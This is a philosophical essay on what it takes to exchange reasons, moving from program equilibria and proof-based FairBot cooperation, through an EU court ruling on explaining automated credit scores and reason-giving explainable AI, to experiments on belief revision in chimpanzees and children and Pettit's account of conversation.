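Open source code leaves the payoffs alone but gives the programmers more to choose from. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a text that another program can read. Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects if they are not. If both programmers submit it, the texts match and each gets 2. If one of them submits anything else, the texts no longer match, the other program defects, and the programmer who switched gets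 at most 1. Neither can do better by switching alone, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. (It is a Nash equilibrium, the standard term for choices that nobody can improve on by changing only their own, in the game of choosing programs.)

Tennenholtz proves that the same method extends from the prisoner's dilemma to any game, with any number of players. Programs of this kind can secure every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what she could get if all the others tried to keep her payoff as low as possible. Each program contains the agreed plan and a punishment for any player whose program text differs.

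Tennenholtz says his approach gives a precise meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". A person who says this to a neighbour makes a commitment in the sense used so far, because she could break her word and would then have to answer for it. The program's author has instead written a program that can only follow this rule.

The program also recognises only its own text. Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that the two programs defect against each other if one programmer adds a comment, a note for human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. A programmer could give the program a list of acceptable variants, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that all the relevant reasoning would then happen outside the program. They want agents that can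 "reason on their own somewhat".

### How two FairBots come to cooperate

Barasz and colleagues' simplest such agent is FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers in which logicians can also encode statements about programs. If these axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can score 3 by exploiting it.

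Predicting what two FairBots will do when they meet is harder. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Simulating the other program wouldn't work, because the first would run the second, which would run the first, and so on without end.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, settles the matter. According to the theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence "if *P* is provable, then *P*", it can also prove *P*. This is surprising because it means that even a trustworthy system can't prove that sentence for every *P*. If it proved the sentence for "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1.

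The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be the sentence "if *L* is provable, then *P*", and suppose that *L* is provable. The system can then also prove that *L* is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical, and from these two sentences it can prove *P*. The system can formalize this argument, so it can prove that if *L* is provable, then *P* is provable. We assumed that it can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*", so it can prove "if *L* is provable, then *P*". That sentence is *L*, so *L* is provable, and by the reasoning above the system can prove *P*.

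Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues, who credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, argue as follows.

1. If *A* is provable, then *B* is true, because a proof of *A* is what the second FairBot is looking for. Likewise, if *B* is provable, then *A* is true.
2. So if *A* and *B* are both provable, both are true.
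3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" provides a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*.
4. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, then *A* and *B* are both true. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*).
5. Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence in step 4, since the argument for it uses only logic and the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "*A* and *B*".
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

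Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because each needs a proof in order to cooperate. If a programmer reversed the rule, so that each program cooperated unless it could prove that the other would defect, the two would defect against each other. The proof would follow the same six steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, so a stray comment in the code doesn't stop them. They can also use different axioms, within limits. Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Barasz and colleagues note that a version that stops at some maximum length also works if the maximum is large enough. Critch proves a form of Löb's theorem for programs with such limits. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through the argument for cooperation when a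 FairBot meets its own copy.

### What happens between the programs, and what doesn't

Barasz and colleagues do not discuss whether their agents exchange reasons; this report applies that distinction to their case. The two FairBots can read all of each other's code. They draw inferences and reach an outcome that both programmers prefer to the usual one. But neither program challenges the other, so neither has to answer a challenge or revises its plan because of an answer. If FairBot finds no proof, it defects without asking why the other program contains an awkward clause or suggesting that both would gain if somebody removed it.

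Giving and taking reasons does occur in the paper, but among its authors and readers. FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, where it could have defected and scored 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and design PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. They then consider the objection that being kind to those who trust you blindly might be a virtue, and answer with the example of a man with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and put him in hospital but hasn't, so in the game's terms it is cooperating with him, yet nobody thinks he should repay it by going out and infecting his friends.

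A reader could reply that a trusting neighbour is not much like a virus, and Barasz and colleagues grant that anyone who cared about the virus as much as about his friends would be playing a different game. This exchange of reasons about how to treat unconditional cooperators led to a change of program. FairBot could not have taken part in it. If someone fed FairBot the whole discussion, it would go on searching for the same proof.

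Still, two FairBots can rely on each other without exchanging reasons. This counts against the claim that argument plays a role in agents' dealings that nothing else can play, because reading each other's code seems to play that role in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But the programmers have already settled what the options are, what each outcome is worth and which outcome to aim for. Barasz and colleagues say they do not know how to solve the bargaining problem that remains when several outcomes would suit both sides but not equally, as when two people have to divide a prize. Two people with that problem might argue about who did more of the work, or they might just threaten each other. Barasz and colleagues also call the set-up artificial, because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and perhaps impossibly long computations, and they draw no direct conclusions about human beings.

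Searching for a proof seems to be a form of reasoning. FairBot derives consequences from the other program's code, rather than reacting to it as iron reacts to water, and cooperates only if those consequences support cooperating. In this respect it is like the creature that draws inferences but never answers to anyone. Someone might object that the example was supposed to do without reasoning, but the definition of a discursive agent requires more than inference. A man can silently work out that his colleague will turn up for a meeting without exchanging reasons with the colleague.

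Open programs can also cooperate with hardly any inference. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) builds on a program by Caspar Oesterheld that uses randomness to avoid the endless regress. With a small probability, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies what that program does. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other until one of the simulated copies cooperates without looking, and the rest then copy it in turn. Programs that only simulate can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's can, unless they share a source of random numbers. But in the prisoner's dilemma, two of Oesterheld's programs cooperate without proving anything about each other.

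A different modification would bring the programs closer to discursive agents. Suppose one FairBot sends the other a proof to save it a long search. The other checks the proof, finds a gap at line 12 and sends it back, and the first supplies the missing lemma. This looks like a reason, a challenge and an answer. The pair would be discursive about a single question, whether the first program will cooperate, but they couldn't respond to arguments about whether a proof should be necessary at all. So an agent may be able to exchange reasons about some matters and not others.

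### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The two programmers wanted the same thing and could both read code. A customer turned away by a phone company is in a weaker position. In the European Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian operator refused to sign or extend a contract for 10 euros a month with a woman identified only as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy.

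The agency sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. According to the court in Vienna that later heard the case, the score showed that she had very good credit, which contradicted the decision to refuse her a phone contract.

It took her years to get further. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her more, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. In 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Vienna's city council then declined to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

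She sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the agency should hand over the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also supply a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check what the agency told her. The court then asked the European Court of Justice what the law required.

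The Court required less than the expert's list in some respects and more in others. CK has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the agency from explaining it. She has to be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how it used them. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have changed the result. If the agency had in fact produced two conflicting assessments, it also had to explain the difference.

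The GDPR gives people the right to have a human intervene in certain automated decisions, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly use these rights unless they understand the reasons for the decision. On this reading, information about the logic is useful mainly because it lets the customer argue.

The ruling gives limited support to the view that openness alone is not enough. The Court rejected the formula because an ordinary person could not follow it, and it might have accepted a much simpler one. So the ruling shows that a customer who wants to object needs information she can use, but it does not establish that a reason differs in kind from a piece of information.

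The Court also said that if the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's. The agency may not simply refuse, and Austria may not have a rule that generally lets it. An official who has read the whole algorithm could confirm that the agency told the truth. But if the unpaid bill on CK's record was really her former flatmate's, the official would not know that, and CK would not know that it mattered unless somebody told her the bill had counted.

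### Mechanism, explanation and justification

Suppose, as an invented example, that the agency's formula deducts forty points from anyone who has moved house twice in three years, and that CK has done so. She might want three things from the agency.

She might want the mechanism, meaning the formula and the numbers that went into it, from which an expert could recalculate her score exactly. She might want an explanation, which would tell her that the agency found her not creditworthy because she had moved twice, and that with one move she would have passed. She could then have the record corrected if she has moved only once, or wait a year if she has moved twice. Or she might want a justification, which would tell her why moving house should count against somebody who wants a 10-euro phone contract. The agency might say that people who move often leave more bills unpaid. She might answer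 that she moved because both of her landlords sold their properties, and that she has never missed a payment. If this is a good answer, the agency ought to change its assessment, even though its formula worked perfectly and its explanation was true.

The mechanism and the explanation both involve explanatory reasons, while the justification involves normative ones. *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (Letia and Groza, 2013) describes a firm that misses a delivery date. If the firm says that its own supplier hasn't sent the parts, it explains the delay but may still be at fault. If it says that an emergency prevents it from delivering, it may justify the delay, but the customer learns little about what happened.

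Letia and Groza formalize this in a logic with one symbol for "justifies" and another for "explains". In their system, if any step toward a conclusion is only an explanation, the conclusion is only explained. In CK's case, the agency might well be able to justify giving low scores to people who are unlikely to pay. But if it can only describe how the formula placed her in that group, it has explained her low score without justifying it.

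Another feature of their logic suits CK less well. Adding a justification for a claim never removes an existing one, because Letia and Groza treat the norms in force as fixed and known to everyone. But CK means her reply about her landlords to remove a justification. She accepts that frequent moves usually suggest unpaid bills but says that hers do not. Similarly, looking at a cloth is usually a good way to tell that it is red, but not under an orange lamp. A system that could not take a reply like CK's into account could give her a justification but could not let her contest it.

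The Court's suggestion about different data counts as explanation. Sometimes it will also be all she needs to contest the decision. If the agency told her she would have passed as a man, she wouldn't need to hear its case for counting her sex. In the example of the house moves, though, she would know what had counted against her but would have to guess why, and might waste her one letter of complaint on the wrong point.

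### Reasons for the person who decides

So far the person asking for reasons has been the one turned away. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the person who decides needs them too. Their example is Herbert, a personnel manager who excludes April, a Black woman, from a shortlist on a computer system's recommendation. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to think it isn't, since a trustworthy body has accredited it.

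Baum and colleagues start from the idea that somebody should be responsible when such a decision wrongs a person. People who expect blame take more care, and April ought to have someone she can justly be angry with. If nobody is responsible, she is morally in the same position as the victim of a natural disaster, which seems wrong, since many people helped build and use the system. But it may be hard to justify blaming the developers or the manager who bought it, because many people contributed, none of them may have been able to foresee this particular result, and the system may be the least biased that anyone could have built. Baum and colleagues conclude that a human being will often need to receive the system's recommendation and make the decision.

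Putting Herbert there is not enough to make him responsible. If a woman flips a light switch and a freak wiring fault electrocutes her neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution, because she had no way of knowing she was causing it. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. If the system showed him that it had used her college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college is historically Black and become suspicious.

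Baum and colleagues add a second version, in which Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, while the system ranks her lower in the top ten. He was impressed by her degree, her languages and her work abroad. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with exactly this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. And there would be little point in having the system if it were useful to him only when its ranking matched his.

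They argue that an explanation in terms of motivating reasons would help him, by which they mean only the information that led the system to its recommendation. The explanation should also give the role each piece of information played. Herbert and the system may disagree about a fact, such as how long April has worked in the field, or they may agree on every fact but disagree about what the facts count for. Suppose both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system no longer counts the Yale degree in April's favour, and it counts the bribe against her as evidence of poor character. Herbert, who is not very scrupulous, also disregards the degree but counts the bribe in her favour, because it suggests a rich and well-connected family.

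Suppose Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not paid the bribe. The Court thought this kind of statement could be enough for CK. Baum and colleagues say it leaves Herbert unable to tell whether the bribe cancelled a point in April's favour, counted against her, or did both. He accepts that the bribe cancels the point but not that it counts against her, so he still doesn't know what to do with the recommendation. This seems a fair criticism of such statements as a basis for weighing reasons, though a few more of them might resolve his uncertainty, such as what the system would have recommended for an applicant with no Yale degree and no bribe.

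A deeper difficulty is that the system may not have any reasons to report. Baum and colleagues allow that some systems may solve their task without a real decision process, and that in others the process may be beyond human understanding. They suggest building a simpler system that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar applicants, and taking the reasons from that. An existing method called LIME already explains predictions through a simpler stand-in. If such a method reveals that a system labels a picture "wolf" because there is snow in it, the user has learned something useful. But the stand-in's reasons may not be the ones that led to the original system's output, and Baum and colleagues themselves want explanations that cite what really contributed. In a later talk, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend the stronger claim that it can be fitting to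 explain what an AI system does by its own practical reasons. When a system writes out its reasons in fluent sentences, there is also doubt about whether those sentences are true.

Even if all this worked, the system would not be a discursive agent. It would give reasons, and Herbert would check them, weigh them against his own and perhaps change his mind. If he found a flaw, he could overrule the system, but it would still make the same recommendation about the next applicant like April. Baum and colleagues do not claim that the system would be a discursive agent. They want it to enable a person to answer for a decision, and they recommend interactive explanations that would let that person ask for more detail. They also accept that some decisions should be made without such a person, as when a self-driving car must act too quickly for an explanation or when only the choice of a film is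 at stake.

### Whether human officials meet the standard

Before computers scored customers, a clerk might have turned CK away after glancing at her shoes. Few people would have asked the clerk for the procedure and principles he had actually applied. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, as reported by Young (2022), note that judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision. In their view, people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

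Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the objection in two premises. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument. The second premise looks weak even if the first is true, because the human standard may be too low. If clerks have been turning people away because of their shoes, that is a reason to ask more of clerks. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further, arguing that in some kinds of situation it is right to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people.

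The objection is stronger against Baum and colleagues than either reply suggests. They compare the system with a human expert who gives reasons for a recommendation, and their argument requires that those reasons actually produced the recommendation. But people are often wrong about why they chose as they did. If Herbert asked a colleague instead of a computer, he might get an explanation that had little to do with the colleague's real motives. In that case, on Baum and colleagues' view, he would be no better placed to know what he was doing.

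But much of what people ask of officials is a justification for the decision, not an account of their motives. A planning officer who turns down a loft extension might say that it would block the neighbour's light. The owner can measure the angle of the sun in December and show that it wouldn't. The officer has given a normative reason and the owner has refuted it, so he has to find a better one or approve the extension, even if he really refused because he disliked the drawings. Evidence that officials lack insight into their own minds does not weaken this demand for justification. Officials who never give reasons fail to meet it, just as a bare score does.

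A credit agency could meet this requirement while keeping an opaque formula, if someone with the authority to overrule the score had to defend each refusal on grounds the customer could dispute. CK would not need to know how the formula worked, but the person defending the refusal would need to know enough about it to tell her more than that her score was low.

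## Chimpanzees that weigh evidence and children who are asked why

An official who defends a decision has to be able to see that it might be wrong. Davidson thought that a creature needs this ability to have any beliefs, and that only creatures that talk to one another have it. If he was right, a chimpanzee has no beliefs to revise, even if it looks for food in clever ways.

### Davidson's route from belief to language

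In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson discusses the philosopher Norman Malcolm's example of a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks under the oak. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat is up the oak. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson doubts that anything could settle whether the dog thinks of it as an oak, as the oldest tree, or as a tree at all. He argues that a creature can think of something as a tree only if it has many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and that they burn.

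This makes it hard to say what the dog believes, but it doesn't show that the dog believes nothing. Davidson has a further argument for that conclusion, which goes roughly as follows.

1. A creature with beliefs can be surprised. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket, and turns the pocket out to find nothing there, realises that what he believed was false.
2. To realise this, he needs the concept of a belief, so a creature without that concept has no beliefs.
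3. To have the concept of a belief is to grasp the difference between how one takes things to be and how they are.
4. A creature can grasp this difference only by communicating with another. Each responds to the same thing, and when their responses differ they learn that a view of the thing can come apart from the thing itself.
5. So only creatures that communicate through language have beliefs.

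Davidson admits that he cannot prove the fourth step. He says only that he has no idea how else a creature could arrive at the notion of objective truth.

Most critics object earlier, at the second step. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, imagine a thirsty gazelle that looks round a waterhole, sees no predators and believes it is safe to drink. Then it hears a rustle in the bushes, comes to believe it is not safe, and runs. The gazelle can change its mind about the waterhole without thinking about its own mind. It has to represent two incompatible states of affairs one after the other, which is much easier than comparing them as open possibilities. Children can deny something false at about two, well before they can reliably handle "either this or that". The man with the empty pocket may well think "I was wrong", but he could also just stop believing the coin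 is there and look in his coat.

In reply to examples like the gazelle, Davidson allows that we often have no better way to explain an animal's behaviour than to ascribe beliefs to it, but points out that someone who knew no engineering might have no better way to explain the behaviour of a heat-seeking missile. To resist the comparison, a critic needs examples of animals doing something with evidence that a missile doesn't do. Other critics also deny the fourth step. They think an animal might grasp the difference between how things seem and how they are without ever having talked to anyone.

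### When a source turns out to be unreliable

The gazelle shows what Melis and Monsó call unreflective responsiveness to evidence. It treats the rustle as a reason without thinking of it as one. Melis and Monsó think such responsiveness is widespread. For example, great apes double-check where food is when they have a lot to lose by being wrong or when checking is easy, and rhesus macaques decline a memory test when they can't remember the answer.

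Reflective responsiveness requires an agent to identify something as evidence and to assess how good it is. People usually show this by answering a "why" question. In Melis and Monsó's example, Bill expects the unions to call off a rail strike. When asked why, he says he heard on BBC radio that the employers had accepted the workers' demands. His answer shows that he identified the news as relevant, unlike the weather forecast, and judged that it makes the end of the strike likely. Since animals can't give such answers, many philosophers have concluded that they can't reflect on evidence either.

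Melis and Monsó look for a sign of reflection that doesn't depend on speech, and find it in responses to undermining defeaters. An undermining defeater gives someone a reason to drop a belief without giving her a reason to believe the opposite. Ben's remark about the orange lamp was one, since the cloth could still have been red. The rustle in the bushes is different because it bears directly on whether the waterhole is safe. According to Melis and Monsó, a creature that discounts a clue because its source is unreliable has to think about the clue as evidence, which is a basic form of reflection.

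An animal that stops following a source that has misled it might simply be fed up with finding nothing, so Melis and Monsó suggest checking what it does when it first meets the same source in a new setting, before it has been disappointed there. They find something like this in an experiment by Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who repeatedly played vervet monkeys a recording of one individual's "wrr", a call that signals another group is near, when none was. The monkeys soon took little notice of that individual's wrrs. They also paid less attention when the same individual seemed to give a different call with a similar meaning, though they did not ignore it altogether.

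Chimpanzees have also chosen between a large grape that looked small through a lens and a small grape that looked large. Every chimpanzee in this test passed. They might have learned to pick whichever grape looked smaller, but chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn such a rule. Melis and Monsó think it more likely that they understood how the lens affected what they saw. If so, chimpanzees grasp the difference between seeming and being, which casts doubt on Davidson's fourth step. But neither experiment was designed to test for undermining defeaters, and when they wrote, Melis and Monsó knew of no published study that was.

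### Two boxes, a rattle and a stone

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues tested this more directly in *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (*Science*, 2025), working with chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. In the basic task, a chimpanzee faced two boxes, one of which held food. An experimenter gave it a clue in favour of one box, and it made a choice. The experimenter then gave it a clue in favour of the other box, and it could keep its choice or switch.

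Seeing food through a window in a box was strong evidence, while hearing something rattle when the experimenter shook a box was weak, since other things rattle too. Chimpanzees that heard the rattle first and then saw food in the other box tended to switch boxes, while those that saw the food first and then heard a rattle from the other box tended to keep their first choice.

The order of the clues helps to rule out simpler explanations. An animal that always followed the latest clue would have switched both times, and one that always kept to its first choice would never have switched. The chimpanzees might still have followed the more striking clue and forgotten the other, so another experiment used three boxes, with strong evidence for one, weak evidence for the second and none for the third. When the experimenter took away the box with strong evidence, the chimpanzees preferred the box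 with weak evidence to the box with none, so they must have kept track of the weaker clue too. Schleihauf and colleagues also compared the animals' choices with computer models, and rational belief revision explained the choices better than a preference for the latest or most obvious signal.

The experimenters then undermined some of the clues by showing the chimpanzees that a stone had made the rattle, or that the food in the window was only a picture. The chimpanzees tended to stop relying on a clue once they had seen what was wrong with it. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent and weigh their evidence rather than merely react to it.

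The experiments leave little doubt that the chimpanzees were responsive to reasons, and in a more demanding way than the gazelle was. It is less certain that they were reflecting. When the stone comes out of the box, a chimpanzee might think "that noise was bad evidence", but it might also think "a stone made that noise", which is a thought about boxes and stones rather than about evidence. Either thought would lead it to stop expecting food. Melis and Monsó would favour the first reading, which fits the results as a whole well, but an animal good at working out what causes what might behave much the same way.

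On either reading, the results count against the view that a state means something only if its owner can exchange reasons. It is hard to explain why a chimpanzee trusts a glimpse of food more than a rattle, and discounts the rattle once it sees the stone, without supposing that it takes the food to be in one box rather than the other. A heat-seeking missile does not weigh evidence in this way. Davidson could still ask whether the chimpanzee thinks of the box as a box, but the chimpanzee can have a belief that is less precise than any English sentence.

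The chimpanzees are much like the creature described earlier, which notices and corrects conflicts among its beliefs without answering to anyone. Nobody asked them why they chose a box, and nobody relied on their choice. The stone gave them a reason to doubt their evidence, as Ben's remark did for Ann. But Ann could have replied that the lamp wasn't orange enough to matter, while a chimpanzee can't tell the experimenter that a box with a stone in it might also contain food. The experiments also didn't give one chimpanzee the chance to correct another that had only heard the rattle.

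### Reasons that hold in one place and not in another

All of this happened with food in boxes, and an animal that reasons well in one setting may not do so in another. Hurley describes animals as occupying "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons of their own that they cannot apply elsewhere. A monkey might see that A dominates B and that B dominates C, and treat A as dominant over C without having seen A and C together. But if the same monkey knew that tree A has more fruit than tree B, and tree B more than tree C, it might be unable to work out that A has more than C. Hurley presents this only as a possibility, but she finds real cases that seem to fit.

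A chimpanzee called Sheba, who worked with the psychologist Sarah Boysen, could point to either of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in the dish she pointed to, and Sheba got the others, so she should have pointed to the smaller pile. She kept pointing to the larger one. Boysen had already taught her the numerals from 1 to 4, and now put numerals in the dishes instead of sweets. Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number, and so got more sweets. When Boysen put real sweets back in the dishes, Sheba again pointed to the larger pile.

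Sheba may have known what to do but been unable to resist the sweets. Hurley thinks it more likely that the numerals made the reason available to her. In a later version with five chimpanzees, some choices were between a pile of sweets and a numeral. If temptation were the only problem, the animals should have been drawn to the sweets, since a numeral isn't tempting. Three of the five did as well as they had with numerals alone. One of the others kept choosing sweets and the other kept choosing numerals, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

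Hurley accepts two of Davidson's conditions for having reasons. An agent must combine its goals and perceptions flexibly, so that it can try another means to the same end, and it must be able to make mistakes. She drops his further condition that it must be able to interpret other minds. A thermostat combines a target with a reading, but nothing makes it wrong about its target rather than right about a different one. Hurley thinks an animal can be wrong because it is more complex and flexible than a thermostat and because evolution has given its behaviour a function that it can fail to perform. She admits this argument isn't conclusive, but she doesn't think adding concepts or language would make the problem easier, because philosophers also find it hard to say what makes a human speaker mistaken about a rule rather than faithful to a different one.

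People also reason well in some contexts but not in others. In a test devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and are asked which to turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, and Hurley reports that 90 to 95 per cent of people get it wrong. They do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and they are looking for cheats. Hurley's explanation is that people don't always use their general abilities, and that what they say can be evidence of those abilities even when they fail to use them.

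Someone who turns over the wrong card also differs from Sheba in that other people can explain his mistake to him, a difference Hurley does not draw out. A friend can tell him that a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, and can compare the 7 to an under-age customer in a bar whose glass nobody has checked. He can usually see the point and turn over the right card next time. Boysen could change what was in the dishes, but she had no way to tell Sheba that the real sweets worked like the numerals. Exchanging reasons can help an agent who understands a reason in one setting to understand it in another.

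### When children begin to argue back

Children don't begin by exchanging reasons either, even once they can talk. In *Children's Meta-Talk in Their Collaborative Decision Making with Peers* (2018), Bahar Köymen and Michael Tomasello asked same-age pairs of five- and seven-year-olds to decide what a strange animal needed, such as whether it ate rocks or sand. The two children in each pair had heard different things, and in the most important condition, one child's informant had first-hand evidence while the other's had only indirect evidence. Pairs of both ages reliably settled on the better-supported answer. Children, especially the older ones, also talked about the evidence and whose was better.

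A second study tested whether younger children would respond to such talk. Three-year-olds and five-year-olds had to reach agreement with a puppet that disagreed with them and explained why its own information was more reliable. When the children's information was in fact weaker, this explanation made five-year-olds more likely to change their minds, but not three-year-olds. The puppet's explanation was an undermining defeater. It showed the children that they had poor grounds for thinking that the animal ate rocks, but not that it ate sand.

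*Young Children's Ability to Produce Valid and Relevant Counter-Arguments* (Köymen, O'Madagain and colleagues, 2020) tested whether children can counter a partner's reason, with 192 children aged three and five. Each child in a pair privately learned a reason to favor one solution to a problem, and one of them also learned a fact that refuted the partner's reason. The five-year-olds could pick out this fact and use it against their partner, while the three-year-olds could not. Other three-year-olds could produce good counter-arguments after they heard discussions that contrasted good ones with bad ones.

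The training may have taught these children to reason, or it may only have shown them what an argument is for and when to use a fact they already understood. Either way, they learned part of how to exchange reasons by hearing other people argue. The results also show that having language isn't enough to exchange reasons. Three-year-olds speak in sentences and can say what they want, but they often can't yet answer a partner's reason with a better one. Davidson's argument groups them with adults, although in these experiments they lacked the ability that makes an agent discursive.

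### What conversation might have done for us

Pettit's *When Minds Converse* (2025) tries to explain how a mind like ours could come from conversation. He imagines a species of "humanoids" that are like humans in every way that doesn't depend on language, and asks what would happen if they acquired a simple language. Pettit offers this as a thought experiment and does not claim that history followed it step by step.

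In an interview for the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, Pettit describes two abilities of other primates that could help explain the first words. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for different predators, but apparently without meaning to inform anyone. A chimpanzee that needs a stick from the next cage will reach for it in view of its neighbour, and the neighbour, seeing what it wants, will usually hand the stick over. A creature that used signs like the vervets' for a purpose like the chimpanzee's would have a simple language.

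The humanoids depend on one another to survive, so they have reason to share information. They also have reason to be careful about it, because others will stop helping a humanoid that misleads them. They learn to ask questions. One asks what the animal in the distance is, and another, standing higher up, looks hard and answers that it is a lion. By answering, the second humanoid also finds something out for itself. It can then ask itself questions and try to answer them, and Pettit regards this as thinking in the strict sense.

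Disagreement also requires speakers to support their claims. O'Madagain (2026), in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, illustrates Pettit's argument with the example of two hunters who disagree about whether the deer are in the valley or on the mountain. They can't hunt together until they settle the matter, so each has to find evidence and put it into words. Speakers who expect such challenges learn to make claims only when they have enough support for them, which is what Pettit means by judgement. He gives similar accounts of reasoning and of "percipience", the ability to ask whether to accept what one's senses suggest.

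O'Madagain points out an advantage of this approach over older theories that put language first. If children learn to think about beliefs by learning to say "Sally thinks that the ball is in the box", it is hard to see how they could learn what the sentence means without already being able to think about beliefs. Jerry Fodor raised this kind of objection to the idea that language creates thought. For the most part, Pettit avoids it because he claims that conversation creates pressure to develop certain abilities, not that sentences supply the means of thinking. In the same way, a colder climate favours animals with thicker fur but doesn't produce the fur.

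The second half of the book is about what speakers owe each other. Suppose a friend asks whether you are coming to tonight's game. If you say "I think I intend to" and then don't turn up, you can say that you misread your own mind, or that you changed it. If you say "I'll be there", you are no longer reporting on your mind, so you can't say that you misread it, though you can still say that you changed it. Pettit calls this an avowal, a way of stating your attitude that makes you answerable for living up to it. If you promise to come, you can't use the excuse that you changed your mind either. Each step makes failure harder to excuse, and so gives your friend more reason to trust what you say.

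Others can then encourage a speaker to keep her word. For example, they might tell her before a difficult meeting that she can tell the truth. If she lies, they can tell her afterwards that she could have told the truth. For Pettit, this is what holding someone responsible amounts to. She can also make commitments to herself and reproach herself when she breaks them. Pettit thinks she then has something like a conscience and is close to being a person.

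### Apes that check without a disagreement

O'Madagain's objection concerns judgement. He and his colleagues had already compared great apes with three- and five-year-old children in *Great Apes and Human Children Rationally Monitor Their Decisions* (2022). In the apes' version, as Melis and Monsó describe it, two boxes held rewards of different sizes, and an ape looked through a window in each and chose one. The experimenters then turned the boxes to reveal a second window, which in some trials had a lens that made the reward look larger or smaller than it was. The ape could peer in from above before making its final choice, and was more likely to do so when the two views conflicted.

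The children were looking for a marble to use in a game. When a three-year-old received two conflicting pieces of evidence on her own, she usually relied on the second without checking. She was much more likely to check when a partner had received the conflicting evidence instead and she saw the partner choose the other location. This is what one would expect from Pettit's story of the hunters. O'Madagain reports that apes, by contrast, checked more often than three-year-olds when their own evidence conflicted, but largely ignored a partner that chose differently.

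O'Madagain concludes that human children may well come to weigh evidence through disagreement, but that this isn't the only way. A predator that stops to look again when the signs conflict will catch more prey than one that follows each new sign, so even a predator that lives alone has a reason to develop something like judgement. Pettit's story shows that conversation could produce this ability. O'Madagain finds the suggestion in several places in the book that only conversation could do so, and his evidence counts against it.

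The apes' indifference to their partners is harder to interpret. They may not see another ape's choice as evidence about where the reward is, or they may expect little help from a potential rival. Hurley discusses experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee more often goes for food that a dominant one hasn't seen, so chimpanzees seem to keep track of what others have seen when competing with them. She suggests, cautiously, that they may find this easier in competition than in cooperation. If so, apes may be able to notice disagreements but lack interest in settling them.

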